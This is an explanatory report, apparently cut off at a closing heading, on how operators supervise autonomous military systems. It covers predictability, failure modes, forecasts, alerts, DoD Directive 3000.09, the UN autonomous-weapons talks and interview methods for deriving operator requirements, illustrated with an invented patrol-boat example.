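# Predictability and anomaly detection in autonomous military systems: forecasts, historical context and automated alerts for operators

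## Autonomous military systems and the people who supervise them

An autonomous military system is a machine or program that, once started, carries out part of a military task without a person directing each step. Examples include aerial drones, unmanned boats, air-defence batteries that select and shoot at incoming missiles, satellites that choose what to photograph, and planning software that proposes targets or routes. Many carry no weapons. According to Anews' *Why is the world struggling to regulate 'killer robots'?* (2026), some autonomous weapons do not use artificial intelligence, and some military drones are not autonomous weapons because a remote pilot makes every decision about force.

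The operator is the person who supervises one or more of these systems during a mission and can intervene. In an invented example with illustrative figures, one operator ashore supervises eight unmanned patrol boats watching a stretch of coast. The boats steer themselves, avoid traffic and report what their sensors detect. The operator has nothing to do for most of a ten-hour watch. Then one boat starts to close on a ferry, or heads for a boundary it must not cross, and the operator has to notice in time to change its course.

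Supervising autonomous systems will probably become a common military job. Vincent (2026) reported in *Internal Pentagon memo sets near-term deadlines to firm up Autonomous Warfare Command* that the US military wants a new four-star headquarters, responsible for its scattered drone efforts, to reach initial operational capability by 1 October 2027. The headquarters' mission is to field large numbers of cheap unmanned systems quickly, which seems likely to give each operator more machines to supervise.

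### What the operator can do

In the most familiar arrangement, the system proposes and a person approves. An air-defence console marks a radar track as hostile and waits for a key press, and a planning tool lists six targets, from which an officer removes two. Because nothing happens until the operator acts, inattention causes delay, which may be serious in air defence. The larger danger is an operator who approves whatever the system proposes.

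Supervision with a power to stop reverses the default, so the system acts and continues to act unless the operator objects. The US Department of Defense calls such weapons "operator-supervised" and still counts them as autonomous, according to DefenseScoop's *Pentagon updates guidance for development, fielding and employment of autonomous weapon systems* (2023). People are poor at watching screens for hours when little happens, and they can miss an action they should stop. If boat five turns towards a fishing fleet while the operator is looking at boat two, boat five keeps turning.

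Operators sometimes have no link to an autonomous system, for example when a jammer drowns out the radio, an underwater vehicle dives, or a satellite passes out of range of its ground station. For these periods, they have to exercise their judgement in advance by setting limits on the system's area of operation, duration and types of target.

One mission can involve more than one of these arrangements. According to Mother Jones' *We Like War Too Much to Agree on Autonomous Weapon Regulations* (2026), many drones in the war between Russia and Ukraine carry AI that takes control for the last 500 metres of the approach. At an illustrative speed of 25 metres a second, this takes 20 seconds. A person may have chosen the target, but nobody can call the drone back if the link has been lost by then. Labelling a whole system by its level of autonomy hides such changes. Just Security's *The Pentagon's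 Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don't Need an Overhaul* also warns that writers routinely confuse semi-autonomous, operator-supervised and fully autonomous weapons, and that this confusion can lead to dangerous oversights in deployment.

It is hard to establish how often each arrangement occurs in combat because, as Anews notes, public information does not always show how far a person took part in a given attack. Activists say that armed drones able to strike independently have appeared in a few conflicts but not on a wide scale, according to WFTV's *Nations agree to extend talks on AI killer robots*, an Associated Press report. In NDTV's *Pentagon Sees Bigger Role For AI In Setting Military Targets*, Bloomberg reported that the Pentagon had revised its targeting doctrine in April 2026. The revision describes an expected future move from systems in which a human initiates actions to "systems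 where AI initiates actions with human monitoring". A Pentagon official told Bloomberg that a human is always in the loop for critical operational decisions and that the department's AI does not select or strike targets on its own. In the doctrine, the Pentagon also expects AI to raise the tempo of operations, which would leave a monitoring human less time to object.

### Two senses of predictability

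Predictability is how well a person can foresee what a system will do in the conditions where it is used. Holland Michel (2020) distinguishes two senses of the word in *The Black Box, Unlocked*, a study for UNIDIR, the UN's disarmament research institute.

In one sense, the technical one, predictability is how consistently a system performs its function, measured against its record in tests and earlier use. Suppose a patrol boat's vision software correctly picks out small craft in 97 of 100 trials, month after month. It is highly predictable in this sense, and an engineer can quantify that. Software that consistently scored 60 would also be predictable, though less accurate.

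Operational predictability is how far a person can foresee the system's particular actions in a real setting. An operator who knows that the boat detects 97 of 100 craft still cannot tell which three it will miss, or what it will do after missing one. At sea, the boat will meet combinations of glare, traffic, weather and hostile action that the trials did not include. The longer it runs and the more choices it has, the more its path can branch. A boat with good test results can therefore still do much that its operator does not expect. The reverse is also possible. A crude autopilot that holds one heading and stalls one day in five is unreliable, but its course is easy to predict.

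Holland Michel pairs predictability with understandability, the requirement that a system act for reasons people can understand. A system can have either quality without the other. An operator who has watched a boat for months may predict its turns without knowing why it makes them, and an engineer who knows the code may still fail to predict what eight boats will do in a crowded strait. Testing before deployment mostly establishes technical predictability, but the operator on watch needs operational predictability, much of which has to come from what the operator can see, look up or remember during the mission.

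### How a system goes off course

The first US policy on autonomous weapons, from 2012, listed causes of failure. The excerpt quoted by the Federation of American Scientists (FAS) includes human error, failures of human-machine interaction, malfunctions, degraded communications, coding errors and enemy cyber attack. Sorting the causes by how the trouble begins is more useful to an operator. The examples are invented and all involve the patrol boats.

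- A component fault. The steering gear on boat three sticks, and the boat turns wider than it should.
- Unfamiliar input. The vision software meets a fish farm, which its training images lacked, takes the floats for a group of small craft and goes to investigate.
- A wrong mode or instruction. Someone swaps two digits in a waypoint, and the boat sails faithfully to the wrong place.
- Slow drift. A compass error grows by a tenth of a degree a day. No day looks different from the day before, and after two months the boat is six degrees off.
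- Interaction with other systems. Two boats meet, each gives way to the other, and they circle.
- Enemy deception. An adversary broadcasts false satellite-navigation signals, so that the boat reports itself on its route while it heads into foreign waters.

In the cases of the waypoint and the circling boats, every component would pass inspection, so software that looks only for faulty parts would find none. When navigation signals are false, the display looks normal, and only an independent source, such as a shore radar, would reveal the discrepancy. Drift and component faults gradually reduce technical predictability, so repeated measurement can catch them. The problems with the fish farm and the circling boats came from a failure to foresee what would happen in a particular setting.

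All six can produce an anomaly, which is behaviour that departs from what is normal or planned, whether or not it proves harmful. For example, a boat that leaves its route to avoid a drifting container is behaving anomalously but appropriately. If the route contains a wrong waypoint, a boat that follows it exactly departs from the plan the operator intended but not from the plan in its computer.

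### Four aids for the operator

Four things can help an operator notice a problem in time. A forecast shows the system's likely next actions, for example as a line on the chart showing where boat five will be in three minutes. History is a record of normal behaviour under stated conditions, which the operator compares with what the boat is doing now. It is hard to judge a wide turn, for instance, without knowing how this boat usually turns in this wind. An automated alert fires when a condition that someone set in advance is met, such as a boat coming within 500 metres of the boundary. A learned cue is a perceptible sign, often slight, from which an experienced person infers that something is wrong, such as a boat that pauses before each turn.

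An alert works only if someone thought of the condition beforehand, while a cue is useful only to someone who has seen enough boats. When the link is down, no live aid reaches the operator, so forecasts and historical context can help only before launch, and onboard software has to check the system's behaviour while it operates. MITRE, a US non-profit research organisation, has drawn up interview questions to find out which aid a particular operator lacks.

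Four more terms describe how well such aids perform. A false alarm is an alert when there is no real problem, and a miss is a real problem that triggers no alert. The base rate is the share of checks that fall within a real problem. For example, software that checks eight boats once a minute for ten hours makes 4,800 checks, and if three of those fall within a real problem, the base rate is one in 1,600. Lead time is the time between a warning and the last moment when intervention still works.

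Lead time is usually shorter than it looks. Suppose a boat is travelling at 10 metres a second and the alert fires 1,200 metres from the boundary. The boat would reach the boundary in two minutes, but it needs 400 metres to turn away, so the order has to arrive while it is still at least that far out. That leaves a lead time of 80 seconds, in which the operator has to see the alert, understand it, decide and act.

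### What the rules ask

The main US policy is Department of Defense Directive 3000.09, *Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2023), which replaced a version Deputy Secretary Ashton Carter issued in November 2012 (Congressional Research Service, 2026). It requires designs that let commanders and operators exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force", but it does not require them to approve each strike.

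Several of its clauses concern detecting and responding to problems. Tests must give sufficient confidence that a weapon will function as anticipated in realistic conditions against adversaries who adapt. The weapon must complete engagements within the time, area and other limits that the commander and operator intended; if it cannot, it must break off or get further input from the operator. The interface must make clear which actions belong to the operator and which to the system, give transparent feedback on the system's status, and provide clear procedures for switching functions on and off. AI capabilities must be able to detect and avoid unintended consequences, and people must be able to disengage or deactivate a system that behaves in unintended ways. After fielding, the military departments must watch for changes in the system's design or surroundings that require new tests, a duty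 that is most demanding for systems that keep learning in use.

Status feedback gives an operator much less information than a forecast. A display reading "engine normal, patrol mode, fuel 60 per cent" would arguably satisfy the interface clause without showing the operator where the boat will turn.

The directive also excludes unarmed platforms and anything that is not a weapon system, including unarmed patrol boats and most satellites and planning tools. Most autonomous weapons need approval from three senior officials before formal development and again before fielding. But the directive exempts operator-supervised weapons that defend deployed autonomous vessels against materiel targets. If the eight boats carried such guns to defend themselves against incoming drones, the guns would not need this approval. *Defining Autonomy*, from the Washington think tank CSIS, argues for treating the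 whole kill chain, the sequence of steps that leads to a strike, as a weapon system. That would bring much of the planning software under the directive.

The 2023 text may not last, because NSPM-11, a memorandum President Trump signed on 5 June 2026, ordered an update within 90 days and a review every year after that. The deadline passed in early September, but no revised version appears to have become public by early December, so the 2023 text remains the one to read. Senator Ruben Gallego (2026) asked the Pentagon how the new directive would prevent friendly fire, and warned that adversaries might manipulate hastily fielded systems to cause incidents. The Pentagon has disclosed little about how it applies the current rules, according to DefenseScoop's *Lawmaker questions Pentagon's plan to revise autonomous weapons policy* (2026), so outsiders can say little about how well they work.

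International talks on autonomous weapons take place under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons, a 1980 treaty with protocols on mines, incendiary weapons and blinding lasers. On 4 September 2026, after 30 days of formal meetings over three years, the convention's Group of Governmental Experts on lethal autonomous weapons systems (GGE on LAWS) adopted a set of elements for a possible instrument. All 128 states parties agreed to it, according to the Italian Foreign Ministry (2026). The GGE on LAWS's *Rolling text* (2025), a draft from the previous December, characterised such a weapon as a combination of weapons and technological components that can identify, select and engage a target without human intervention.

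The adopted text was not yet public when AFP's *UN agrees text on lethal autonomous weapons* (2026) appeared two days after adoption, but the group's chair, Ambassador Robert in den Bosch, described it the following week. His speech is in the United Nations' *Seventh Review Conference of the High Contracting Parties*, a machine-made transcript of a preparatory meeting. The text's elements require human judgement and control, and they include measures to reduce risk across a weapon's life. Those measures rest on a requirement that people can understand the weapon's use and anticipated effects in different circumstances, which is close to operational predictability. The draft's wording had gone further. Three days before adoption, Human Rights Watch urged states in *Convention on Conventional Weapons Group of Governmental Experts on Lethal Autonomous Weapons* (2026) to keep the draft's provisions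 that systems be "predictable, reliable, traceable, and explainable". Austria complained afterwards that a few delegations had forced fundamental changes at the last minute and that important paragraphs had gone. It is unclear from these accounts whether the word "predictable" survived.

The review conference of 16–20 November then considered the elements and gave an expert group two years to develop an instrument and recommend whether it should be binding, Anews reported. Nearly 100 countries had pushed for quick adoption of binding rules, according to Mother Jones, and the United States, Israel and Russia were among those opposed. The convention works by consensus, so any state can block a result.

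The International Committee of the Red Cross wants a binding ban on unpredictable autonomous weapons and on those that target people directly, with restrictions on the rest. It bases its argument on existing law, which requires parties to a conflict to distinguish civilians from combatants, avoid disproportionate harm to civilians and take feasible precautions. They can't meet these duties without some idea of what an attack will do, and a person who activates an autonomous weapon may not know which target it will strike, or when or where. The Red Cross contrasts such weapons with a bullet, whose path is distinct and predictable.

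Russia put the opposing view most plainly at the September meeting. Its delegate said that international humanitarian law already applies in full to weapons that use AI, and that he saw no convincing case for further prohibitions or restrictions. On this view, human control matters, but each state should choose what form that control takes, and autonomous weapons may even reduce harm.

The Russian position has some logic, because existing law arguably already forbids an attack if the commander cannot foresee it well enough to judge its effect on civilians. But existing law does not supply a shared standard for the weapon before anyone uses it, and leaving the form of control to each state makes such a standard less likely. Mines are a useful comparison. A mine is simple and does the same thing every time, but nobody can foresee who will step on it, and states thought that reason enough to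 give mines their own protocol. The weak point in the Red Cross position is the word "unpredictable". The comparison with a bullet suggests the operational sense, in which every autonomous weapon is unpredictable to some degree, so a ban would have to define how much foresight is enough. Holland Michel asked in 2020 what level of predictability a given use requires, and states have not agreed on an answer.

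## Finding out what operators need

Designers have to find out which decisions operators need help with, because each aid takes up attention and every alert brings some false alarms. The people who know most about this already do the job or something close to it. Cognitive task analysis, much of which is careful interviewing, is a family of methods for learning from these people which decisions they make, what makes those decisions hard, and which signs and strategies they rely on.

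The *Human-Machine Teaming Systems Engineering Guide* by McDermott, Dominguez and colleagues (2018), produced by MITRE with the US Air Force Research Laboratory, contains an interview designed for autonomous systems. It grew out of a complaint by McDermott, Walker and colleagues (2017), in *Quenching the Thirst for Human-Machine Teaming Guidance*, that research on how people work with automation was not reaching the systems the military fields. They sorted through 76 papers, summarised 39 and grouped the advice under ten themes, including predictability, directing attention, and calibrated trust, which means knowing when to rely on a system and when not to. The interview builds on the Critical Decision Method, which takes an expert through a difficult past incident, and the Knowledge Audit, which asks for short, concrete examples of particular skills.

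### The interview

The interview takes 90 minutes. In the first 30, the interviewer describes the planned system and asks what the expert's three to five main tasks are, which of them are mentally hardest, and how the expert uses current automation, which may differ from what its designers intended. The interviewer can also ask about a difficult incident, such as a time when communications were poor and nobody was sure what was going on. The Knowledge Audit takes the other 60 minutes. If the expert has only an hour, McDermott and colleagues suggest shortening or dropping the discussion of current automation and the incident. The drawback is that the incident is the part of the interview that depends least on the expert's imagination.

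They ask for at least three to five experts in each role, so that one or two people's experience does not skew the results. A system with a pilot, a co-pilot and a mission manager therefore needs at least nine interviews, which they call a bare minimum. For the patrol boats, the roles would include maintainers as well as operators, because a maintainer may know about a slow compass error that no operator has noticed.

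Four of the questions correspond closely to the four aids.

For forecasts, the interviewer asks what the expert must understand about what might happen next, and how far ahead the forecast should reach (the forecast horizon), whether minutes, hours, days or weeks. Many experts will probably need more than one horizon, since avoiding a ferry requires looking minutes ahead and planning fuel requires looking hours ahead. The interviewer also asks how much missions vary. If one patrol is much like another, past patrols are a reasonable basis for a forecast.

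To find out what historical context operators need, the interviewer asks the expert about a time when they needed past information to know what to do. The guide's example is a satellite's typical movements, which an operator has to know to predict its next move or spot an anomaly. The designer learns from the answer which record to keep and, if the interviewer asks follow-up questions, how far back it should go and which conditions it should cover. An expert who cannot recall such a time may have little use for a history display.

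The question about alerts is when the expert would want a tripwire, or automated alert, and what information it should include. The guide's example is an airfare alert that fires when a flight from Denver to New York costs less than $300. This example works well because it has a quantity, a threshold and an obvious next step. Experts' own answers may lack a threshold and an obvious next step.

In the printable version of the interview, the question is whether such an alert "is a need", and few people will turn down help that takes them no effort. Fitzgerald, Morris and colleagues (2024), in *Building Trust in Human-Machine Teaming for Autonomous Space Sensing*, adapted the interview for people who work with US Space Force telescopes. They asked whether people ever set tripwires or alerts and what they tracked with them. That is probably the better question, because an alert that someone has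 already taken the trouble to set up is stronger evidence of a need than one they would accept if offered.

The last of the four questions is whether there are nuances that people learn over time to recognize as signs that things are "heading south". Engineers may be able to turn some of these cues into alerts if they can find a matching measurement, and the rest become training material. McDermott and colleagues mark this question as especially productive, along with one about the anomalies the expert worries about most.

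Other questions help identify where an aid would fail. The interviewer asks when the system typically gives unreliable information, such as when a radio link drops in a canyon, and which anomalies are routine. An alert designed without these answers will produce false alarms every day. The interviewer also asks which part of the job the expert would least like to hand to a newcomer, because the answer can reveal a skill the expert no longer notices.

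### From answers to requirements

After the interviews, analysts code their notes, which means labelling each statement with the themes it concerns, usually no more than two or three. They keep enough of each question for the answer to make sense alone, because a reader cannot interpret "Yes, it takes into account the terrain" without knowing that the subject was movement times. They then group the statements by theme and write either user stories, which describe who wants what and why, or requirements, which specify what the system "shall" do.

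They can derive requirements from what the experts say, or start with the guide's list of general requirements and make them more specific. For example, one general requirement is that the operator can redirect the automation's tasks. For an autonomous telescope, McDermott and colleagues narrowed this to redirecting the telescope if it starts to close its dome.

The general requirements are deliberately broad, and most of the work is in narrowing them. Many cannot be tested as written. One requires the automation to behave as the operator expects "under all circumstances", which no finite set of tests could establish. Another requires it to alert the operator to behaviour that deviates from normal, but a designer still has to define normal.

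Suppose a patrol-boat operator says, "I'd want it to shout if one of them's getting a bit close to the line." (The operator and all the figures are invented.) An analyst would code this under directing attention and predictability. The request is too vague to build or test, so the interviewer asks which line, how close is too close, and what the operator would do. The line is the edge of another state's waters, and a boat's distance from it matters less than how soon the boat would cross it. A boat running parallel to the line 300 metres away is fine, while one heading straight for it from a kilometre away is not. The operator would need about a minute to look, decide and send a new course.

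The user story is: as an operator watching eight boats, I want to know when a boat is about to cross the boundary, so that I can turn it away. The requirement might then read:

> When a boat's present course and speed would take it across the boundary within 180 seconds, the console shall sound an alert within 2 seconds and show the boat's number, its projected track and the time left before it crosses.

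A tester can send a boat towards the boundary at several speeds and angles and check whether the console meets the requirement. The 180 seconds are provisional until someone calculates the lead time properly, and a second requirement has to limit false alarms. Without the follow-up questions, though, a designer might have taken "close" literally and based the alert on distance, and it would have gone off whenever a boat patrolled along the boundary.

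### The IMPACT evaluation

The guide also has a shorter set of questions for judging an existing system. For each theme, the expert rates the system high, medium or low and explains what works and what is missing. McDermott and colleagues tried these questions in July 2017 on Advanced IMPACT, a prototype control station that US military laboratories and partners from the Five Eyes countries had used in experiments. According to a project overview, *Intelligent Multi-Unmanned Vehicle Planner with Adaptive Collaborative/Control Technologies (Impact)* (2017), the station teams one operator with a mix of unmanned vehicles. The operator gives high-level commands called "plays", and the software allocates vehicles and plans their routes.

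Some of it worked well. When the operator called a play, a progress bar showed what the software was working on, and vehicles rerouted around restricted airspace that the evaluators introduced. But when the software started a play on its own, the play just appeared in a list, and the operator had to investigate why. When a vehicle's sensor failed, the vehicle carried on until the operator noticed the problem and dealt with it. McDermott and colleagues suggested that software agents could intervene in future and notify the operator.

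A forecast would not catch the failed sensors. A drone with a dead camera can still fly its planned route, so its forecast position would be correct and the map would look normal, although the drone was no longer observing anything. An alert on the sensor's condition would catch the failure. The prototype could already handle new restricted airspace, presumably because its designers had anticipated it.

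The pilot evaluation tested both the questionnaire and the control station. McDermott and colleagues published only an excerpt of the results. They did not report the number of respondents, how many sensors failed or how long the vehicles continued, so the finding shows a gap in the design but not how serious it is. Written answers grew shorter and less useful as the questionnaire went on, and the researchers now recommend asking the questions in person.

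### One interview about the patrol boats

The following interview is invented, and its figures are illustrative. The operator has spent eleven years on crewed patrol craft and eight months supervising the eight unmanned boats in trials. An analyst uses the interview notes to identify eight decisions that the operator makes on watch or just before it.

The guide has no rule for choosing between kinds of aid. A workable one starts from what the operator lacks at the moment of decision:

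- If the operator already notices in time, or would do nothing differently, add nothing.
- If the operator can see where things are but not where they will be, add a forecast.
- If the operator can see what a boat is doing but not whether that is usual, add a history display.
- If someone can state the condition in advance, and it could arise without the operator seeing it, add an alert.
- If more than one of the last three applies, combine the aids.

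| Decision | What the operator said | Aid | Reason |
|---|---|---|---|
| Turn a boat away from the boundary | "I can't watch the line for all eight." | Alert and forecast | The condition is known in advance and can arise unseen. Once the alert sounds, the operator needs to see where the boat is heading. |
| Step in when a boat nears the ferry | "I always watch the ferry. I just can't tell who'll get there first." | Forecast, four minutes ahead | The operator is already looking but cannot see future positions. |
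| Call in a boat that turns wide | "They all turn wide in a northerly. Is it wider than usual?" | History display | A wide turn means little without a record of normal turns in the same wind. |
| Bring a boat home for fuel | "I forget about fuel until somebody mentions it." | Alert | A fuel limit is easy to set in advance and needs no interpretation. |
| Stop trusting a boat's reported position | "If someone's faking the signal, my screen looks perfect." | Alert when the boat's report and the shore radar disagree | The condition is easy to state but invisible on the normal display. |
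| Send a boat into an inlet with no radio | "Once it's in there I've got nothing for twenty minutes." | Forecast and history, before launch | The operator needs the likely route and the record of earlier trips, and no live aid will work inside the inlet. |
| Question a boat that pauses before turning | "It sort of thinks about it. I couldn't tell you how long." | None yet | Nobody can state the condition. Trainers can teach the cue while engineers look for a measurement. |
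| Report a drifting dinghy to the coastguard | "I see it on the camera and I ring them." | None | The operator already notices in time. |

The ferry entry is the most doubtful. It relies on the operator's claim to always watch the ferry, but people judge their own attention poorly late in a ten-hour shift. Position records from past crossings would show how promptly operators stepped in. If they were often late, they would need an alert as well as the forecast.

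A designer might also want an alert on wide turns. In a similar example from the guide, the software alerts an operator when an adversary's satellite departs from its usual pattern, and the operator can then compare its behaviour with the normal record. An alert makes sense when a deviation is urgent, but here the operator has hours to call the boat in, and an alert based on only a few past turns would probably go off too often.

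One interview is not enough to settle any of these entries. Interviewing three to five operators would show the analyst which needs they share and which come from one person's bad experience. MITRE's *Cognitive Engineering Toolkit* (2020) includes a similar "decision requirements table" as an intermediate step in projects of 6 to 12 months. The team fills it in from the interviews, sketches storyboards of the display and then evaluates mock-ups.

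### How far to trust the answers

Experts often answer in generalities. McDermott and colleagues attribute this to politeness, since experts do not want to bore the interviewer with details, and advise asking for an example. This helps, but people with a skill often cannot say how they exercise it, and when questioned they may offer a plausible reason that is not the one they acted on. The operator who says a boat "sort of thinks about it" knows that there is something to report, but operators may also rely on cues without being aware of them, and direct questions will not reveal those. One way to look for them is to replay recorded patrols and ask the operator to stop the recording whenever something seems wrong.

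Interviews are also limited because experts can describe only the deviations they spotted at the time or learned about later. Even the question about important things they missed cannot uncover the rest. An operator who never learned that boat five had strayed over the boundary will not ask for a boundary alert. Designers therefore need incident logs and position records as well as interviews.

Interviewing is also harder if the system does not exist yet. In 2017, McDermott and colleagues claimed only that the Knowledge Audit "may be well-suited to envisioned systems". Experts answer from the systems they know. A former patrol-craft skipper may say that trouble starts with a change in the vibration of the deck, which is true but doesn't help someone ashore unless the boats carry a vibration sensor. Someone who has only worked with crewed craft has probably never seen two unmanned boats circling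 each other. The interviewer's description of the future system may also influence the answers. The guide has interviewers reassure experts that autonomy will not replace them, which the interviewers may be unable to promise.

McDermott and colleagues partly acknowledge the problem. They advise designers to expect automation to change how operators work, and to treat a design as a hypothesis until there is evidence for or against it. On that view, the patrol-boat table is a first draft, and the team should repeat the interviews once operators have used the new displays for some months.

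Engineers can also look for problems without relying on anyone's memory. *Left shifting analysis of Human-Autonomous Team interactions to analyse risks of autonomy* (Larwood, Sutton and Cockburn, 2025) proposes mapping every point at which a person and a machine exchange information, then asking how each exchange could fail. Engineers would ask whether the output is accurate, whether it changes a lot when the input changes a little, and whether it conveys how uncertain it is. The paper's example is an imaginary AI that recommends landing sequences to air traffic controllers. If its recommendations keep changing or take too long to understand, controllers may start to ignore them or accept them without understanding them.

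Asking the same questions about the patrol boats would reveal that a forecast line might jump about with every wave. Operators would not mention this in an interview if they had never seen such a line. The method complements interviews because it can uncover failures nobody has experienced, but it does not show which of them matter to an operator on watch. Larwood and colleagues offer it as an illustration and have not tested it on a real system.

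The fullest published application of the interview comes from work on the Space Force telescopes. Fitzgerald and colleagues held 60-minute interviews with current and future users of MACHINA, software that schedules a worldwide network of telescopes for tracking satellites, and derived 22 requirements. Operators wanted to see an object's past manoeuvres and when a telescope had last observed it. They said missed observations were routine and could often wait, so they wanted alerts about them only for objects they had marked as critical. Without the interviews, a designer might well have built an alert for every missed observation.

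In a group session, four operators drew the display they wanted on a whiteboard. They put history and forecast on the same screen, in a timeline that scrolled back to past observations and forward to planned ones. Fitzgerald and colleagues turned the drawing into mock-ups that showed past successes in green and failures in red.

The sample was small. The paper's text gives eight participants, but its table lists seven. Only one operated the Space Force's established network of deep-space telescopes, below the guide's minimum of three people per role. Three others were helping to develop MACHINA. Their experience using the software was an advantage, but they may have judged it more favorably than an outsider would.

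The study ended with requirements and mock-ups. Fitzgerald and colleagues did not test whether the new display helped operators notice more or notice things sooner, and they recommended follow-up interviews once MACHINA was in use. The guide's examples, from an Army planning tool and an autonomous telescope, also stop at requirements and user stories. A proper test would have two teams design displays for the same system, one with the interviews and one without, and then compare how many faults operators caught with each. Nobody appears to have published such a test. The main argument for the interviews is therefore that they take little time. Interviewing five operators takes seven and a half hours, although McDermott and colleagues warn that the analysis afterwards is time-consuming.

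## Forecasts and how far ahead they should look

In the invented interview, the patrol-boat operator wanted to know whether a boat or the ferry would reach a crossing point first, and the analyst wrote down a four-minute forecast. Operators can say roughly how far ahead they want to see, but they rarely know how long their response takes or how quickly the software's predictions become inaccurate. Designers can measure both. A useful forecast looks at least as far ahead as the response takes, but not so far that its errors make it unreliable.

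### The shortest useful horizon

When a forecast shows trouble, enough time has to remain for someone to prevent it. For one patrol boat, with illustrative figures, that time has five parts:

- Noticing takes 15 seconds, because the operator is usually looking at another boat.
- Diagnosis takes 40 seconds. The operator works out why the boat is heading that way and whether it matters.
- Decision takes 20 seconds, including the time to enter the order.
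- Link delay takes 5 seconds, for the boat's report to reach the console and the order to go back.
- The boat's own response takes 30 seconds, from the first movement of the rudder until it is clear.

The total is 110 seconds. A forecast that looked only 60 seconds ahead would show the operator collisions that nobody could still prevent.

The first four parts add up to 80 seconds, exactly the lead time the boundary alert gave in the earlier example. That alert would therefore work only if the operator did everything on schedule.

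The same calculation shows whether a person can supervise a machine. Americans for Responsible Innovation (ARI), a Washington advocacy group, cites a classification by the defence analysts Paul Scharre and Michael Horowitz that counts a weapon as fully autonomous if the human cannot observe and correct it in time. By that test, a weapon is fully autonomous if its operator gets a 60-second forecast but needs 110 seconds to respond, even if the weapon is officially supervised.

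Engineers can time the link and the boat with a stopwatch. The time people take varies with the person, the hour and the problem, so a designer who plans for the average will allow too little time in about half of cases. Adding up the slowest plausible time for each part allows too much, since an operator is rarely slow at everything at once. A better method is to time the whole sequence in rehearsals, preferably late in a watch, and plan for the slow runs.

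Some delays occur before the operator sees anything. Ukraine's Zvook network, which identifies drones by their sound, detects them up to 4.8 kilometres away and sends the result to commanders within 12 seconds, according to The Decoder's *Ukraine captures a Russian position using only drones and ground robots* (2026). A drone flying at 50 metres a second, for example, would cover that distance in 96 seconds, so up to an eighth of the time would pass before anyone could react. Requiring several readings before an alert fires adds a similar delay.

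The sum also holds only if the operator has one problem at a time. The operator spends 60 seconds diagnosing a problem and deciding what to do. If two boats get into trouble at the same time, the second has to wait a minute and needs 170 seconds in all, and a third would need 230 seconds.

### The longest useful horizon

Forecasts become less accurate the further ahead they extend. Suppose, again with illustrative figures, that the console's estimate of a boat's current position is wrong by up to 50 metres, and that each second of look-ahead adds 5 metres to the maximum error. The maximum error after t seconds is 50 + 5t metres. If the operator can still make the right decision with an error of up to 1,000 metres, the forecast can extend 190 seconds ahead, when 50 + 5t = 1,000.

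The forecast must therefore extend between 110 and 190 seconds ahead. The interview's figure of four minutes is too long because the error would reach 1,250 metres by then. The draft requirement for the boundary alert specifies 180 seconds, which is just inside the range. Within this range, an operator has time to deal with two boats in trouble at once but not three, which is a reason to question whether one person should supervise eight boats in busy water.

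How fast a forecast's error grows depends mostly on how freely the boat can turn. If a boat moves at 10 metres a second and its true heading differs from the projected one by 30 degrees, it moves 5 metres further from the projected track every second. Real errors seldom grow this steadily. They may stay small while a boat holds its course and jump when it turns to avoid something. Designers should replay recorded patrols, make a forecast from each moment and compare it with where the boat went. They should then report the error that, say, 95 per cent of forecasts stay within, because an average hides the forecasts that would mislead someone.

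Designers can slow the growth in forecast error by having the boat transmit its planned route, so that the console does not have to extrapolate from speed and heading. But the planned route only shows where the boat is supposed to go. If the steering gear sticks, the route on the console stays the same while the boat goes somewhere else. If the console draws both the planned route and the extrapolated track, the operator can see from a growing gap between them that something is wrong.

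How much forecast error is acceptable depends on the decision. An error of a kilometre does not matter for fuel planning, but it may matter a great deal when a boat is near a ferry.

### When the two limits cross

Suppose the ferry decision tolerates an error of only 300 metres. The forecast stays within that limit for 50 seconds, but the operator needs 110 seconds of warning. A forecast that far ahead has an error of 600 metres, which a more attractive display would not reduce.

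One remedy is to shorten the response. An alert might cut the time to notice a problem to 5 seconds, and a rehearsed rule such as "stop any boat that converges with the ferry" might cut diagnosis and decision to 15 seconds combined. If the link delay and the boat's response time stay the same, the total is still too long at 55 seconds. If the boats also slow down near the ferry and so need only 20 seconds to respond, the total falls to 45 seconds.

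A second remedy is to improve the forecast. If the planned route reduced error growth to 2 metres a second, the forecast would stay within the 300-metre tolerance for 125 seconds, and the operator could keep the original procedure. A third is to change the mission so that the decision needs less precision. If the boats stayed far enough from the ferry's route to tolerate a 600-metre error, the two limits would meet at 110 seconds, with no margin.

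If none of these is enough, the boat has to protect itself automatically or stay out of the area. Leaving the operator nominally in charge would be the worst choice, because everyone else would assume that the operator could step in.

### Horizons already in use

Aviation and spaceflight have used forecasts for decades, with horizons that range from seconds to more than a week.

Pilots get the shortest warnings. TCAS II, the collision-avoidance system on airliners, estimates the time until two aircraft are closest by dividing the distance between them by their closing speed. According to the US Federal Aviation Administration's *Introduction to TCAS II Version 7.1* (2011), it alerts the crew to another aircraft 20 to 48 seconds before the closest approach, depending on altitude, and issues an instruction to climb or descend 15 to 35 seconds before it. The timing allows about five seconds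 for the pilot to start the manoeuvre.

That is far less than the patrol boat's 110 seconds because most of the delays in that total are absent with TCAS. The pilot is already in the seat, a voice announces the problem, and the pilot follows an instruction instead of diagnosing the problem and deciding what to do. No radio link separates the pilot from the controls.

Air traffic controllers need more warning because they have to see the conflict, choose a solution and radio a pilot, who then has to turn. Planning tools for en-route controllers look up to about 20 minutes ahead. Short-term conflict alerts in control centres typically look up to about two minutes ahead, to catch conflicts missed during planning.

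| Use | Typical horizon | What has to happen in that time |
|---|---|---|
| Airliner collision avoidance | 15 to 48 seconds | A pilot follows an instruction |
| Air-traffic conflict alert | Up to about 2 minutes | A controller decides and radios a pilot |
| En-route traffic planning | Up to about 20 minutes | A controller adjusts routes before a conflict becomes urgent |
| Military air mission planning | 72 to 96 hours | Staff choose targets and assign aircraft |
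| Satellite collision screening | About 7 to 10 days | Operators refine the orbit, then plan and carry out a manoeuvre |

The figure for mission planning is the usual length of the US joint air tasking cycle, the routine by which headquarters turn a commander's guidance into daily orders for aircraft. A forecast for that purpose covers fuel, weather and which targets will still matter. It cannot predict each aircraft's position to the nearest kilometre, but mission planning does not require that precision.

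Satellites can be forecast far ahead because they mostly follow predictable orbits. The US Space Force screens low orbits about seven days ahead and higher ones about ten. In low orbit, the main source of error is drag from the upper atmosphere, which varies with solar activity. The resulting error along the orbit grows roughly with the square of time. A deliberate manoeuvre invalidates the forecast immediately, which helps explain why the telescope operators Fitzgerald and colleagues interviewed wanted to see an object's past manoeuvres alongside its expected position.

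### When no time remains for a person

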